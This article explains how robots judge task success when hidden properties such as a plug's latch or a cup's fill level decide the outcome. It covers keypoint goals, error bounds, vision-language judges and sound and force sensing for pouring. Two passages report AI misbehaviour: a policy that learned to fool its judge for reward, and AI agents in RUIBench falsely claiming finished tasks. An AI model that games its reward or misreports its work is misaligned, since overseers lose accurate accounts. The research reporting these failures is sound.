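# Robot task success that depends on hidden object properties

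## Why an object in the right place may still mean a failed task

A robot that grasps, moves, assembles or otherwise changes physical objects needs a way to decide when it has finished, and it usually decides by measuring where things are. That is often enough, as when the task is to put a book on a shelf. But success in many household and factory tasks depends on properties that position doesn't reveal, such as how much tea is in the cup, whether the chicken has cooked through, or whether the apple has a bruise under its skin.

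A robot may push a network plug into its socket until a camera measures the right depth and angle, within tolerance, and report success even though the plug has not latched. The latch is a thin plastic tongue that should spring up behind a lip inside the socket. If it stops just short, nothing looks wrong until somebody moves the cable and the plug slides out. Insertion is also hard to judge by sight while it is happening. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on scoring robot tasks automatically, points out that less of the inserted part stays visible as an object goes deeper into a cavity, so a score based on appearance can fall while the insertion is going well.

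A robot's *completion check* is the rule or model it uses to determine whether a task is done. For the plug, the check compared measured positions with desired ones. It could instead have been a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images or video with text as input and outputs text, applied to a recording of the attempt. Either kind of check can pass a failed task as done, as with the loose plug (a *false acceptance*), or report a finished task as failed (a *false rejection*). The state of the latch is a *hidden property*, a fact about an object that determines whether the task succeeds but cannot be inferred from the positions of its visible parts.

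### Goals written as positions

Position has a strong claim to be the language of robot goals, and the reason lies in how well it works. A *keypoint* is a labelled 3D point on an object, such as the centre of a mug's rim, that a robot detects and tracks. A *keypoint target* is a goal stated as positions, distances or angles that keypoints must reach. Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *kPAM*, introduced the approach with the instruction "put the mug upright on the table". They gave the mug two keypoints, the centre of its bottom, b, and the centre of its top. The robot's action is a rigid transformation T, meaning a rotation and a shift that carry the whole mug from where it lies to where it should stand. If g is the target spot on the table, the goal contains one constraint,

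‖Tb − g‖ = 0,

which requires the transformed bottom point to land exactly on the target. It also contains a cost,

(1 − ⟨u, Ra⟩)²,

where a is the direction from the mug's bottom to its top, R is the rotation contained in T, and u points straight up. The inner product ⟨u, Ra⟩ equals 1 when the mug is upright, so the cost is then zero, and it grows as the mug leans. An off-the-shelf solver finds the T that meets the constraint at the lowest cost, and the robot grasps the mug and carries the motion out. Designers can add further terms in the same style, for instance one that keeps every keypoint above the table surface.

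Older methods specified a full pose, the position and orientation of a template mug, and moved every mug to that pose. This fails when mugs differ in size. A small mug in the template's pose can miss the rack it should hang from, and a large one would have to pass through the table. Specifying the goal with two or three well-chosen points on the object avoids the problem because this ignores the rest of the shape. Manuelli and colleagues trained a detector on 10 shoes, then had their robot place 20 unfamiliar shoes on a rack five times each. It failed twice in 100 trials. It hung regular-sized mugs by their handles every time, but very small mugs, with handles under 2 cm, only half the time.

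In *kPAM*, a person writes the costs and constraints. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM instead. The system numbers candidate keypoints on a picture of the scene and passes the picture and an instruction to GPT-4o, which writes short Python functions of the keypoint coordinates k. A constraint f holds when f(k) ≤ 0. Pouring tea has three stages: grasping the handle, bringing the spout over the cup, and tilting the pot. A further constraint keeps the pot upright on the way to the cup. The solver reruns about ten times a second, so the robot can adjust if somebody moves the cup. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded in 44.3% of trials with machine-written constraints and 68.6% with constraints written by people, compared with 10% for an earlier system.

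Recent work still uses this form. *EmboAlign* (2026) also has a VLM turn an instruction into functions of keypoints that count as satisfied at or below zero. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers the constraints from recorded demonstrations instead of using a VLM, but they are still distances and orientations. Other robots have no written goal. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motions directly. A robot controlled this way still needs a check for when the task is complete.

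Many of the failures in these experiments are geometric errors. The largest share of *ReKep*'s errors came from the point tracker, which is less reliable when one object passes in front of another, and one of *kPAM*'s mugs ended upside down because the detector confused its top with its bottom. Better tracking and detection would prevent these errors but would not help with the loose plug.

Huang and colleagues count a tea-pouring trial as a success if the pot stays upright until the pouring stage and the spout finishes aligned and tilted over the cup. That is a reasonable test of the motion, which is what they were studying, but a robot could pass it with an empty pot. Similarly, *kPAM 2.0* (Gao and Tedrake, 2021) counts a whiteboard-wiping trial as a failure if the eraser strays more than 2 cm from the edge of the board or presses with less than 5 newtons. The criterion does not include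 whether the writing was erased.

### Two states, one verdict

We can split the state of the world into the visible geometry q, which is everything the keypoints record, and the hidden property h. Task success depends on both. For the plug, q must be within tolerance and h must be "latched".

The split has a precedent in planning theory. *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2009) divides a robot's state into a part x that its sensors reveal fully and a part y that they reveal only partially. The robot keeps a belief about y, which is a probability for each value y might have. In one example, a robot has an accurate compass but no satellite positioning, so its heading belongs to x and its position, which is uncertain, belongs to y.

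Enlarging q with more keypoints, or with the object's whole surface, adds only geometric information. Gao and Tedrake (2019) observed in *kPAM-SC* that sparse keypoints don't let a planner reason about collisions, balance or the stability of a grasp, so they added a completed 3D shape. This improves planning, but it can't show whether an opaque mug is full or empty, because the outer surface is the same either way.

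Putting a keypoint on the latch itself would not show whether it has caught. *kPAM* allows keypoints that the camera cannot see, such as the bottom centre of a mug, which is often out of view and which the detector infers from the visible parts. This works because a mug is rigid, so its visible parts determine where the bottom must be. But a plug's housing can look the same whether the latch has caught or stopped short, so the detector could only return whichever latch position is more common.

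From here the argument is short. Take two plugs with the same q, one latched and one not. A completion check that reads only q receives the same input for both, so it gives the same verdict for both, and one of the verdicts is wrong. Now consider all the plugs that share this q. If the check accepts them, it errs with probability P(failure | q), and if it rejects them, with probability P(success | q). Tossing a coin to decide gives an error rate somewhere between the two. At that q, then, no check can have an error rate below

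min{P(success | q), P(failure | q)}.

The average of this quantity over all the values of q that occur is the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define it as the lowest expected error that any classifier can reach. This bound doesn't depend on how the check works, so a larger network or more training data can reduce a poor check's error to the bound but not below it. Ishida and colleagues also use the bound to detect possible overfitting, since a model with a lower error than the bound may have overfitted its test set. A position-only check with an error below the bound on latches would be suspect for the same reason.

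Suppose 100 plugs are all within tolerance but only 90 are latched, and the measured positions give no information about which 90. The position check accepts all 100, so it makes 10 false acceptances. The table compares it with other rules given the same positions. For rules that involve chance, the figures are averages.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
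|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every plug | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Accept nine in ten at random | 9 | 9 | 82% | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reject every plug | 0 | 90 | 10% | 0.50 |

Accepting everything is the best of these, and no other rule on the same positions does better on average. Yet 90% flatters it, since the check has not caught a single loose plug. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this. It is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, and guessing gives 0.50. The accept-all rule judges every success correctly and no failure, which comes to 0.50. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, note that a rule which always names the commoner class can have almost no error while learning nothing, and they derive the lowest possible balanced error. Where the chance of success given the measurement is η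 and the overall share of successes is θ, it is the average of

½ min{η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ)}.

For these plugs, η and θ are both 0.9, so each ratio is 1 and the lowest balanced error is one half. By this measure, position does not help predict task success once a plug is within tolerance.

A position check can still identify plugs that have failed to reach the target depth. A plug lying on the floor, for example, has not latched, and the check is right to reject it. Reaching the target depth is best thought of as a *proxy signal*, something measurable that usually accompanies the hidden property, as browning usually accompanies doneness. How far to trust a proxy depends on the process that produced the objects. If a worn mould produces plugs that latch only half the time, the same check with the same tolerances and the same readings will make 50 false acceptances in 100 instead of 10.

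Only a process that fails less often or a measurement that depends on the hidden property h can lower the error floor. If ten plugs out of 100 were loose, and a tug pulled out nine of them and left every latched plug in place, a check that used the tug would make one error in 100.

### Hidden from which sensor?

The floor depends on how q is measured, because a property is hidden only relative to a particular sensor. If loose plugs tend to stick out of the socket by a third of a millimetre, the q from a camera that resolves a tenth of a millimetre contains some information about the latch, but the q from a camera too coarse to detect that gap contains none.

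Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured in simulation how much the choice of sensor affects the detection of failures that a robot has mistaken for successes. A scripted two-armed robot inserted pegs, and Bedi kept 500 attempts that the robot's own check had passed as successful, 159 of which had actually failed. One detector looked for these failures using *proprioception*, a robot's measurements of its own joint positions, velocities and torques; this one used joint velocities. It caught 65% of the failures in held-out attempts, while a detector that used only the peg's location and apparent size in the final camera image caught 94%. Their balanced accuracies, which also count the true successes, work out to about 0.73 and 0.96.

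Neither figure transfers directly to a latch. The failed pegs had ended up away from the socket, which a camera shows well. The joint figure is probably too high, as Bedi says, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the informative differences in velocity were around one part in a thousand. An extra sensor does not necessarily help either, since adding force data to the joint detector made no measurable difference.

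A camera can miss a property for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the property is too small to resolve. In *kPAM 2.0*, the keypoints were typically off by about 5 mm with the camera 80 cm away, while the printed pegs had 0.2 mm of clearance in their holes. For USB ports, Gao and Tedrake reduced the error to 2 mm by moving the camera closer for a second look, and they used measured contact forces to guide the rest of the insertion. The robot still failed in 9 of 20 attempts at the USB port, but a robot that only pushed downward failed in all 20. The resolution a sensor needs depends on the task, as Ong and colleagues note, and an error of 5 mm hardly matters when a robot is standing a mug on a shelf.

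Other properties don't show in an ordinary image at any resolution but can be detected with another kind of sensor. A hot bottle and a cold one can look alike in visible light but quite different in a thermal image. The pressure of an eraser on a whiteboard hardly shows in a picture, but a *force/torque sensor*, usually mounted at the wrist to measure the pushes and twists acting on the hand, can detect it. The robot needs this measurement to wipe the board reliably. When Gao and Tedrake's robot replayed the wiping motion without regulating the force, it failed 16 times in 20, compared with once in 25 with force control.

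Some properties give no signal until something acts on the object. A closed carton on a table may be full or empty, and a passive sensor pointed at it may not register the difference, but lifting it puts the weight on the robot's wrist. Bohg, Hausman and colleagues (2016) include weight, roughness and softness in this group in *Interactive Perception*, a survey of robots that push, shake and lift things to perceive them. They argue that forceful contact creates a sensory signal that would not otherwise exist. Handling an object can even make its shape easier to recognize. In an experiment by James Gibson that the survey describes, people had to pick out one irregular object from a set. They were right 49% of the time from a single picture, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could turn them in their hands.

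A *probe* is an action taken to gain information, such as a tug on a plug or a trial lift. Probes take time, and some alter or damage the thing they test. A single property can be hidden in more than one of these ways, as with the latch. The gap behind the tongue may be both too small for the camera to resolve and out of its view. Images don't capture the click of the latch catching. Pulling on the plug reveals whether it will hold.

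## How well camera-based judges recognise success

Most robots already have cameras, so a vision-language model (VLM) is the easiest way to add a check that a task was completed. It needs only the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and one model can check a stack of cups, a closed drawer and an inserted plug without a separate rule for each. Researchers call a VLM used this way a judge.

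### From recording to verdict

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes one design in full. The model receives the instruction, ten frames spaced evenly through the main camera's video, and the last frame from any other camera. Success means that the task is complete when the recording ends, so a cup that reaches the shelf and then falls off counts as a failure. The model gives a score to each of two possible answers, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". Apart from a tiny correction to each score, the probability of success is

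p = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T)).

The constant T controls how extreme the probabilities are. Chen fitted it on separate recordings and set it at 0.9. An attempt passes if p exceeds 0.5. Each verdict takes about a quarter of a second on one graphics processor, and a thousand verdicts cost about 19 cents in computing time.

Other judges write out their reasoning before they answer, and some return more than a yes or no. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* includes a prompt that has the model return the time in seconds when a task was completed, or null if it never was.

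A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, too many for people to review. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses for automatic verdicts on whether an attempt succeeded: rewarding a robot's policy (the program that turns its observations into motions) during learning, filtering training data, ranking policies, and signalling the robot to try again. In all four, developers usually treat the verdict as correct.

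How much an error matters depends on how the judge is used. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used judges to trigger retries on a real robot arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the trials, a person interfered by moving or swapping objects. The table shows total results across the three tasks.

| Judge | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
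|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Same VLM trained on robot failures (Guardian) | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The general VLM helped a lot when most attempts were failing but did harm under normal conditions. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the harm to its poor ability to tell success from failure. A false rejection makes the robot repeat a step it had already done properly, and a more reliable robot has more successes that can be wrongly rejected. Guardian helped in both conditions, and over ten simulated tasks it raised average success from 45% to 54%.

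When a judge's verdict is used as a reward, false acceptances matter more than false rejections, because training reinforces whatever is rewarded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on nut assembly using a VLM's verdicts. Its reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. It had learned to produce scenes that the VLM wrongly accepted (reward hacking). *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini, fail as rewards mainly in this way. A judge's accuracy on ordinary recordings may therefore be a poor guide to its value as a reward, since the policy will drift towards the cases the judge gets wrong.

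### Thirteen judges on 2,197 attempts

Developers have mostly tested judges on recordings from a single project. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 in one such test, but it averaged 0.69 on the broader collection that Navasardyan and colleagues put together for FailBench. The collection has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes from 14 public sources, 12 using real robots and two simulated. Three-quarters of the failures happened on their own while a policy or a human operator controlled the robot. People staged most of the others or made them by altering successful recordings.

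Thirteen models judged the attempts. Six were general-purpose VLMs, two were trained for general robot work, and five were trained to detect robot failures. The table shows seven of the thirteen, with their average balanced accuracy and their scores on two of the sources.

| Model | Type | Average | RoboFAC recordings | REASSEMBLE recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
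| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The best average, 0.77, means roughly one wrong verdict in four, but scores differ widely between sources. The best models caught nearly all the failures in the RoboFAC recordings, where the robot grasps an object badly or leaves it in the wrong position or orientation. No model scored above 0.60 on the REASSEMBLE recordings, where people remotely control an arm as it assembles and takes apart components on a standard test board. A judge that recognised 60% of successes and 60% of failures would catch six of the ten loose plugs in the earlier example and wrongly reject 36 of the 90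 that had latched.

The 0.60 is a rough figure. The REASSEMBLE subset has only 124 attempts, so chance could move a score by almost 0.09 either way, and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.61 when Navasardyan and colleagues reran it. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from hidden properties. The failures include bad grasps and lifts as well as parts that were not fully inserted, and Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may lack knowledge of this particular board or struggle with small parts that need precise handling. Four of the 14 sources recorded force or sound, but the judges received only images and the instruction, so the study can't show whether those signals would have resolved the cases that the images left unclear.

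Training a model to detect failures did not make it a better judge in general. All five specialists averaged lower than the models they were trained from, although for two of them the gap was 0.003 or less. Guardian's training data may explain why. Pacaud and colleagues made its failure examples by altering successes. In simulation, for example, they had the gripper miss the object or stay open. For real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the last image with the first. On the two FailBench sources that come from the same project, Guardian's balanced accuracy was well above its starting model's (0.85 against 0.56, and 0.74 against 0.58). On the other eleven sources that have a balanced accuracy, it averaged 0.60, against 0.64 for the starting model. Learning to notice that an instruction names the wrong object probably does little to help a model notice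 that a peg has stopped just short of its seat.

RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, it classified all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

The stronger general models seem to lean the other way. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B on attempts it had misjudged, and found that it often identified the doubtful point but still answered "success". In one case the reasoning left unresolved whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its mouth, and the model passed the attempt. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside. They read only a small share of one model's errors, informally, and make no statistical claim from it. They did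 measure the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Hard cases may simply get more reasoning, but the difference suggests that too little reasoning isn't the main problem.

Cropping the images helped a little. A first model used four frames and the instruction to draw a rectangle around the area that would decide the outcome. The judge then received only that area, except for images from moving cameras, which were left whole. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. In a variant with Gemma as the judge, blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image helped less than leaving it at its original size. The gain therefore seems to come from removing distractions,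 since none of these steps adds detail. On REASSEMBLE, Gemini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.59, with 12 verdicts corrected and nine made wrong, too small a difference to mean much.

### Newer models, familiar and unfamiliar robots

Models have improved since those in the FailBench panel came out. Chen's October 2026 test includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that RoboJev had trained on, and 459 attempts from laboratory and robot settings absent from RoboJev's robot training.

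The table gives balanced accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the pass mark.

| Model | SO-101: balanced accuracy | SO-101: AUROC | Unseen settings: balanced accuracy | Unseen settings: AUROC |
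|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.952 | 0.993 | 0.782 | 0.890 |
| RoboJev's starting model | 0.881 | 0.979 | 0.794 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.778 | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.791 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.919 | 0.978 | 0.739 | 0.861 |

The SO-101 results are strong evidence in favour of cameras. RoboJev was right about 19 times in 20, and GPT-6 Astra came close with four frames instead of ten and no special training. On the two tasks that were new to RoboJev, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, it reached 92.5%, while Astra and Sol reached 96.3%. Putting a ring on a peg is an insertion task, but success is visible on camera.

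In the unseen settings, RoboJev's advantage over its starting model disappeared, as it did for the specialists in FailBench. Some of RoboJev's drop in balanced accuracy came from the pass mark. Its probabilities were often too low for these robots, so it rejected successful attempts that it had still ranked above most failures. Labelling some attempts on the new robot and adjusting the pass mark could recover part of the loss.

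It is unclear how much the newer models improve on the FailBench scores. The score of 0.93 on the SO-101 recordings looks like a large improvement, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.78 on FailBench attempts from the same source. The unseen settings also overlap with a FailBench source, but there the older models scored 0.83 and 0.78, no worse than the newer ones. Neither comparison is exact, because Chen and the FailBench team selected different attempts from these sources. Chen's test includes nothing comparable to REASSEMBLE, so it does not show whether current models would score above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly.

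### Robots that declare success too early

Sometimes there is no separate judge, and the model that controls the arm also announces when the task is finished. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these announcements are by giving two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, 30 simulated tasks such as setting up a row of dominoes and seating a graphics card in its slot. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming the task was complete, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. About a quarter of Claude Code's completion claims were false, as were a little over a fifth of Codex's.

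Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh session, the instruction and the last images the agent had received before claiming success. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and confirmed more than 95% of the true ones. Codex was running the same model, so the model had already received the evidence and was able to interpret it. In one episode, Codex mentioned that a domino had fallen over but still reported the chain as finished. The fresh session identified the fallen domino as the reason for failure.

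Checks on individual movements were less useful, since a task can fail even when every movement succeeds. When Bai and colleagues added automatic tests of whether each grasp and placement had worked, the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of success fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

VLAs can make a similar mistake without reporting anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call it false completion in *ReViP*. The robot carries on or stops as though it had met the goal when the images show otherwise. They closed a robot's gripper just before it reached a cup, so the joint readings were consistent with a grasp although the hand was empty. In 46 of 50 trials the robot went on to the cup's destination without the cup. When they blanked out the joint readings, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the rest. But success on the normal task fell from 70% to 40%, because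 the robot also needs those readings to move well. A better remedy was to give the policy a VLM's description of the current state of the task, which raised success from 36% to 59% on a set of simulated tasks with dropped, swapped and moved objects.

### Finding the moment, reading the gauge

Google has developed its Gemini Robotics-ER models partly to judge progress and success. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the current model finds the moment when a key event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of a second is harmless when a robot is sorting recordings afterwards, but it could cause a spill during a fast pour. The model was less accurate at estimating progress. When asked to place each frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, it was right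 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The same models can also read instruments, which lets them measure some properties that a camera cannot see directly. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes how the previous version reads a pressure gauge. The model zooms in on the dial, marks points on the image, runs a short program to work out proportions and intervals, and uses its general knowledge to interpret the result. For a sight glass, a window that shows the liquid level inside a piece of equipment, it estimates how full the glass is and allows for the camera's angle. This version read 86% of instruments correctly, and 93% when it could zoom and run code, compared with 23% for the version before it. The current model also reads digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers.

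An instrument turns a hidden property into a visible position. The pressure inside a pipe does not change how the pipe looks, but it moves the needle of a gauge, and keypoints can record the needle's angle. In the previous section's notation, q then contains information about h. This works only if the instrument measures the right thing in the right place. A thermometer on an oven wall measures the air temperature, which is only a proxy for the temperature in the middle of a chicken. Most everyday objects, such as cups, plugs and apples, have no instrument attached.

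### Errors that better vision would leave in place

The published scores mostly cover outcomes that a camera can show. Bai and colleagues ran their second look on 23 of their 30 tasks. They left out six because the result is hard to see in a final frame, as when the robot must identify which of three beakers contains acid, and a seventh because neither agent had completed it. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public collections of robot recordings, who could not determine the outcome in 65 of them. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% on this set is for the other 135. The same selection can happen in training. In *Capek 0.5*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to verify physical states using examples that they had filtered for visual support. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when the aim is to measure how well a judge interprets what is visible, because it would be unfair to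 penalise the judge for missing what the video does not contain. But a robot that has to finish the job will meet those cases too, and the scores do not measure how well it will handle them.

Better vision, or better use of it, could reduce many of the errors in this section. *SOLE-R1* identifies three that recur across models: missing brief events, misreading objects that are only partly in view, and giving credit for an unfinished task because things are close together or lined up. More frames would help models catch brief events. Chen found that RoboJev's AUROC in unseen settings fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it had only the final frames. Another camera would help with objects only partly in view, provided the model compares the views. In one FailBench attempt, Gemma-4-31B judged a grasp successful because some grapes appeared to be between the robot's fingers from one angle, although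 two other views showed them still on the table. Closer attention to the final state would help models avoid giving credit for unfinished tasks. It would also help with the false claims in RUIBench, where looking again at the same pictures was often enough.

None of this helps when success and failure look the same on camera, because the error floor then applies to a VLM too. *TACTIC* (2026), a study of robots with touch sensors, includes a nut-tightening task with no clear visual sign of when the nut is tight. The robot has to detect the slip and sideways strain at its fingertips that occur once the nut stops turning.

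The REASSEMBLE failures probably include some errors that better vision could remove and some that it could not. Giving the same judges the force recordings would help separate the two, since any failure they can detect only with the recordings is one they could not detect from the images. The results would also depend on how success is scored. *TACTIC*, which also includes a USB-C task, counts the insertion as a success when the plug is in the correct position, even if the robot has not forced it in. A camera-based judge could do well by that standard without establishing that the plug was fully seated.

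## Fill level: pouring into a cup the camera cannot see into

A side camera cannot see the liquid in an opaque mug. The bottle and the robot's hand often block an overhead camera's view during a pour, and depth cameras measure clear water unreliably even when nothing is in the way. To fill the mug to 2 cm below the rim, a robot therefore needs another signal, such as the sound of the pour, which changes as the mug fills, or the weight of the bottle, which falls as it empties.

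### Pitch as a ruler

Falling liquid makes the air in a mug vibrate, much as wind does in an organ pipe closed at one end. Bagad, Tapaswi and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound of Water*, set out how the pitch of this vibration depends on the level. The air is still at the liquid's surface and moves most at the mouth, so a quarter of a wavelength fits into the air column. If l is the length of the column and c the speed of sound in air, about 343 metres per second, the lowest resonance is

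f = c/(4l).

A cup 10 cm deep should sound at about 860 Hz when empty and 4,290 Hz with 2 cm of air left.

Real cups sound lower than this, because the vibrating air extends a little way beyond the rim. The usual correction adds 0.62 times the cup's radius R to the length of the column:

f = c/(4(l + 0.62R)).

For a mug 8 cm across, that is an extra 2.5 cm.

| Air left in the mug | Simple formula | With the correction |
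|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 860 Hz | 690 Hz |
| 5 cm | 1,720 Hz | 1,150 Hz |
| 2 cm | 4,290 Hz | 1,910 Hz |
| None | No finite value | 3,460 Hz |

The correction matters most near the top of the mug, where a mistake causes a spill. A robot using the simple formula would wait for 4,290 Hz before stopping, but the mug reaches only 3,460 Hz when full to the brim, so the robot would keep pouring onto the table. The correction also depends on the cup's width, so a robot that does not know the width cannot determine the fill level from a single pitch. A pitch of 1,910 Hz corresponds to 2 cm of air in this mug but 2.9 cm in a cup 5 cm across.

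Comparing two moments in the same pour avoids the problem. The wavelength is λ = c/f = 4(l + 0.62R), and in a straight-sided cup the term with R stays constant, so it drops out of the difference:

l(t) = l(t′) + ¼(λ(t) − λ(t′)).

A robot that knows the length of the air column at one moment t′ can track it from then on without knowing the mug's width. Keypoints could supply that starting length if the mug is empty and its base is thin, because the air column is then almost as long as the mug is tall.

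Bagad and colleagues filmed 805 pours into 50 containers with a phone. Pitch is hard to label by hand, so they first trained a network on 10,000 synthetic pouring sounds whose pitch they had set. They then fine-tuned it on 195 videos of see-through containers, using a second network that estimated the liquid level from the images. On 327 pours into opaque containers absent from training, its estimates of the air column's length were off by an average of 0.71 cm, compared with 9.4 cm for CREPE, a standard pitch detector for music. These tests used complete recordings, so the method could use the end of the pour, when the container was full, as a reference point. A robot that has to stop partway lacks that reference, so the 0.71 cm error does not show how accurately it would stop.

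The method has trouble with bowls, which let the air escape too freely to resonate strongly, and with some narrow-necked bottles, which produce two competing pitches. It also estimates width poorly. On the opaque containers, its estimate of the radius was off by 1.88 cm, and the average radius in the collection is 3.1 cm. Sound can therefore be used to estimate how far the liquid is from the rim, but the volume remains very uncertain.

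### Why weight does not give height

Weight has the opposite strength. A force/torque sensor on the arm that holds the bottle measures how much lighter the bottle has become, which gives the mass m that has left it. Dividing by the liquid's density ρ gives the volume. In an empty, straight-sided cup of radius R, that volume reaches a height of

h = m/(ρπR²).

Pouring 200 g of water fills a mug 8 cm across to a height of 4 cm, and one 6 cm across to 7.1 cm. A cup 5 cm across and 10 cm deep would overflow. A robot that does not know the cup's inner shape, or how much it already held, cannot work out the fill height from the mass poured. A completion check based on that mass would pass all three pours, including the one that overflowed.

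The robot cannot reliably judge a cup's capacity from the outside, because a thick-walled mug holds less than its outline suggests. Density adds a smaller error, since 200 g of cooking oil takes up about 9% more room than 200 g of water.

### PouringNet and MP-Net

Robots were pouring by sound several years before Bagad and colleagues' study. *Making Sense of Audio Vibration for Liquid Height Estimation in Robotic Pouring* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes PouringNet, a network trained on more than 3,000 recordings of people pouring water into a glass, a steel thermos and a mug. A scale under the container recorded the weight throughout each pour. Liang and colleagues had measured the liquid's height at fifteen weights for each container, so they could convert every scale reading into a height.

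PouringNet predicts the length of the air column above the liquid from four seconds of sound. The liquid's height would have been harder to predict, because a tall container and a short one sound alike when their air columns are the same length, even though they hold different depths of liquid. The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one moment to the next, and its training penalised any prediction that the air column was growing. On test recordings of people pouring, 90% of its estimates were within 2 mm of the true length.

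In the robot trials, an arm poured with a fixed motion and stopped when the estimate reached a target. Because a spout on the bottle slowed the flow, Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 30 more pours per container. The average error stayed below 3 mm for the three familiar containers and below 4.5 mm for three new ones, or between 6 and 14 ml in volume. The method also worked with carbonated water and orange juice but not with milk. Liang and colleagues attributed this failure to milk's higher viscosity weakening the sound.

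*Robust Robotic Pouring using Audition and Haptics* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined sound with force in a network called MP-Net. A robot with a force/torque sensor built into the bottle holder made 300 pours, 100 into each of three containers. The team mixed the sound recordings with noise from another robot at various volumes. They also trained one version of the network on force alone and one on sound alone.

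The force-only version learned to predict the air column for an average of the three containers, as expected if weight cannot identify the container. The sound-only version got worse as the noise increased. When the noise was far louder than the pour, MP-Net was at least 27% more accurate than the sound-only version but no better than the force-only one, because it too could do little more than predict for an average container.

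The combination was more useful with moderate noise. MP-Net's average errors ranged from 6 to 24 ml across nine containers, six of them new, while the sound-only version's reached 47 ml. When the noise was more than slight, a sound-only version trained without added noise either stopped pouring immediately or overfilled the container.

MP-Net also failed when the robot poured milk or poured from a low height. The bottle's mouth was normally 31 cm above the scale. At 16 cm, about 6 cm above the rim of the mug, the pour became too quiet. This is a serious limit in a kitchen, where people usually pour from close to the rim to avoid splashing.

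Having both signals allowed Liang and colleagues to estimate the shape of the container as well. If a small added mass Δm raises the liquid by Δh, the radius at that height is

r = √(Δm/(ρπΔh)).

Repeating this up the side of the mug traces its inner profile. After filling a mug this way once, a robot could in principle fill it by weight alone the next time.

### Training on generated sound

Recording thousands of pours is slow, so researchers usually turn to simulation for such work. Simulators can produce convincing images and motions, but realistic sound takes a lot of computation. *The Sound of Simulation* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to produce the sound instead.

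The researchers started from MMAudio, a model that generates soundtracks for silent videos. Its training data contained few pours, so they fine-tuned it on 1,031 clips of real pouring from YouTube and a collection of kitchen videos. In simulation, a robot then poured a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a container's contents, with random changes to the lighting, liquid and container sizes. A virtual camera facing the receiving cup filmed each pour, and the model generated matching sound. The model was also given outlines of the cup and liquid, which helped it work despite the differences between simulated and real video.

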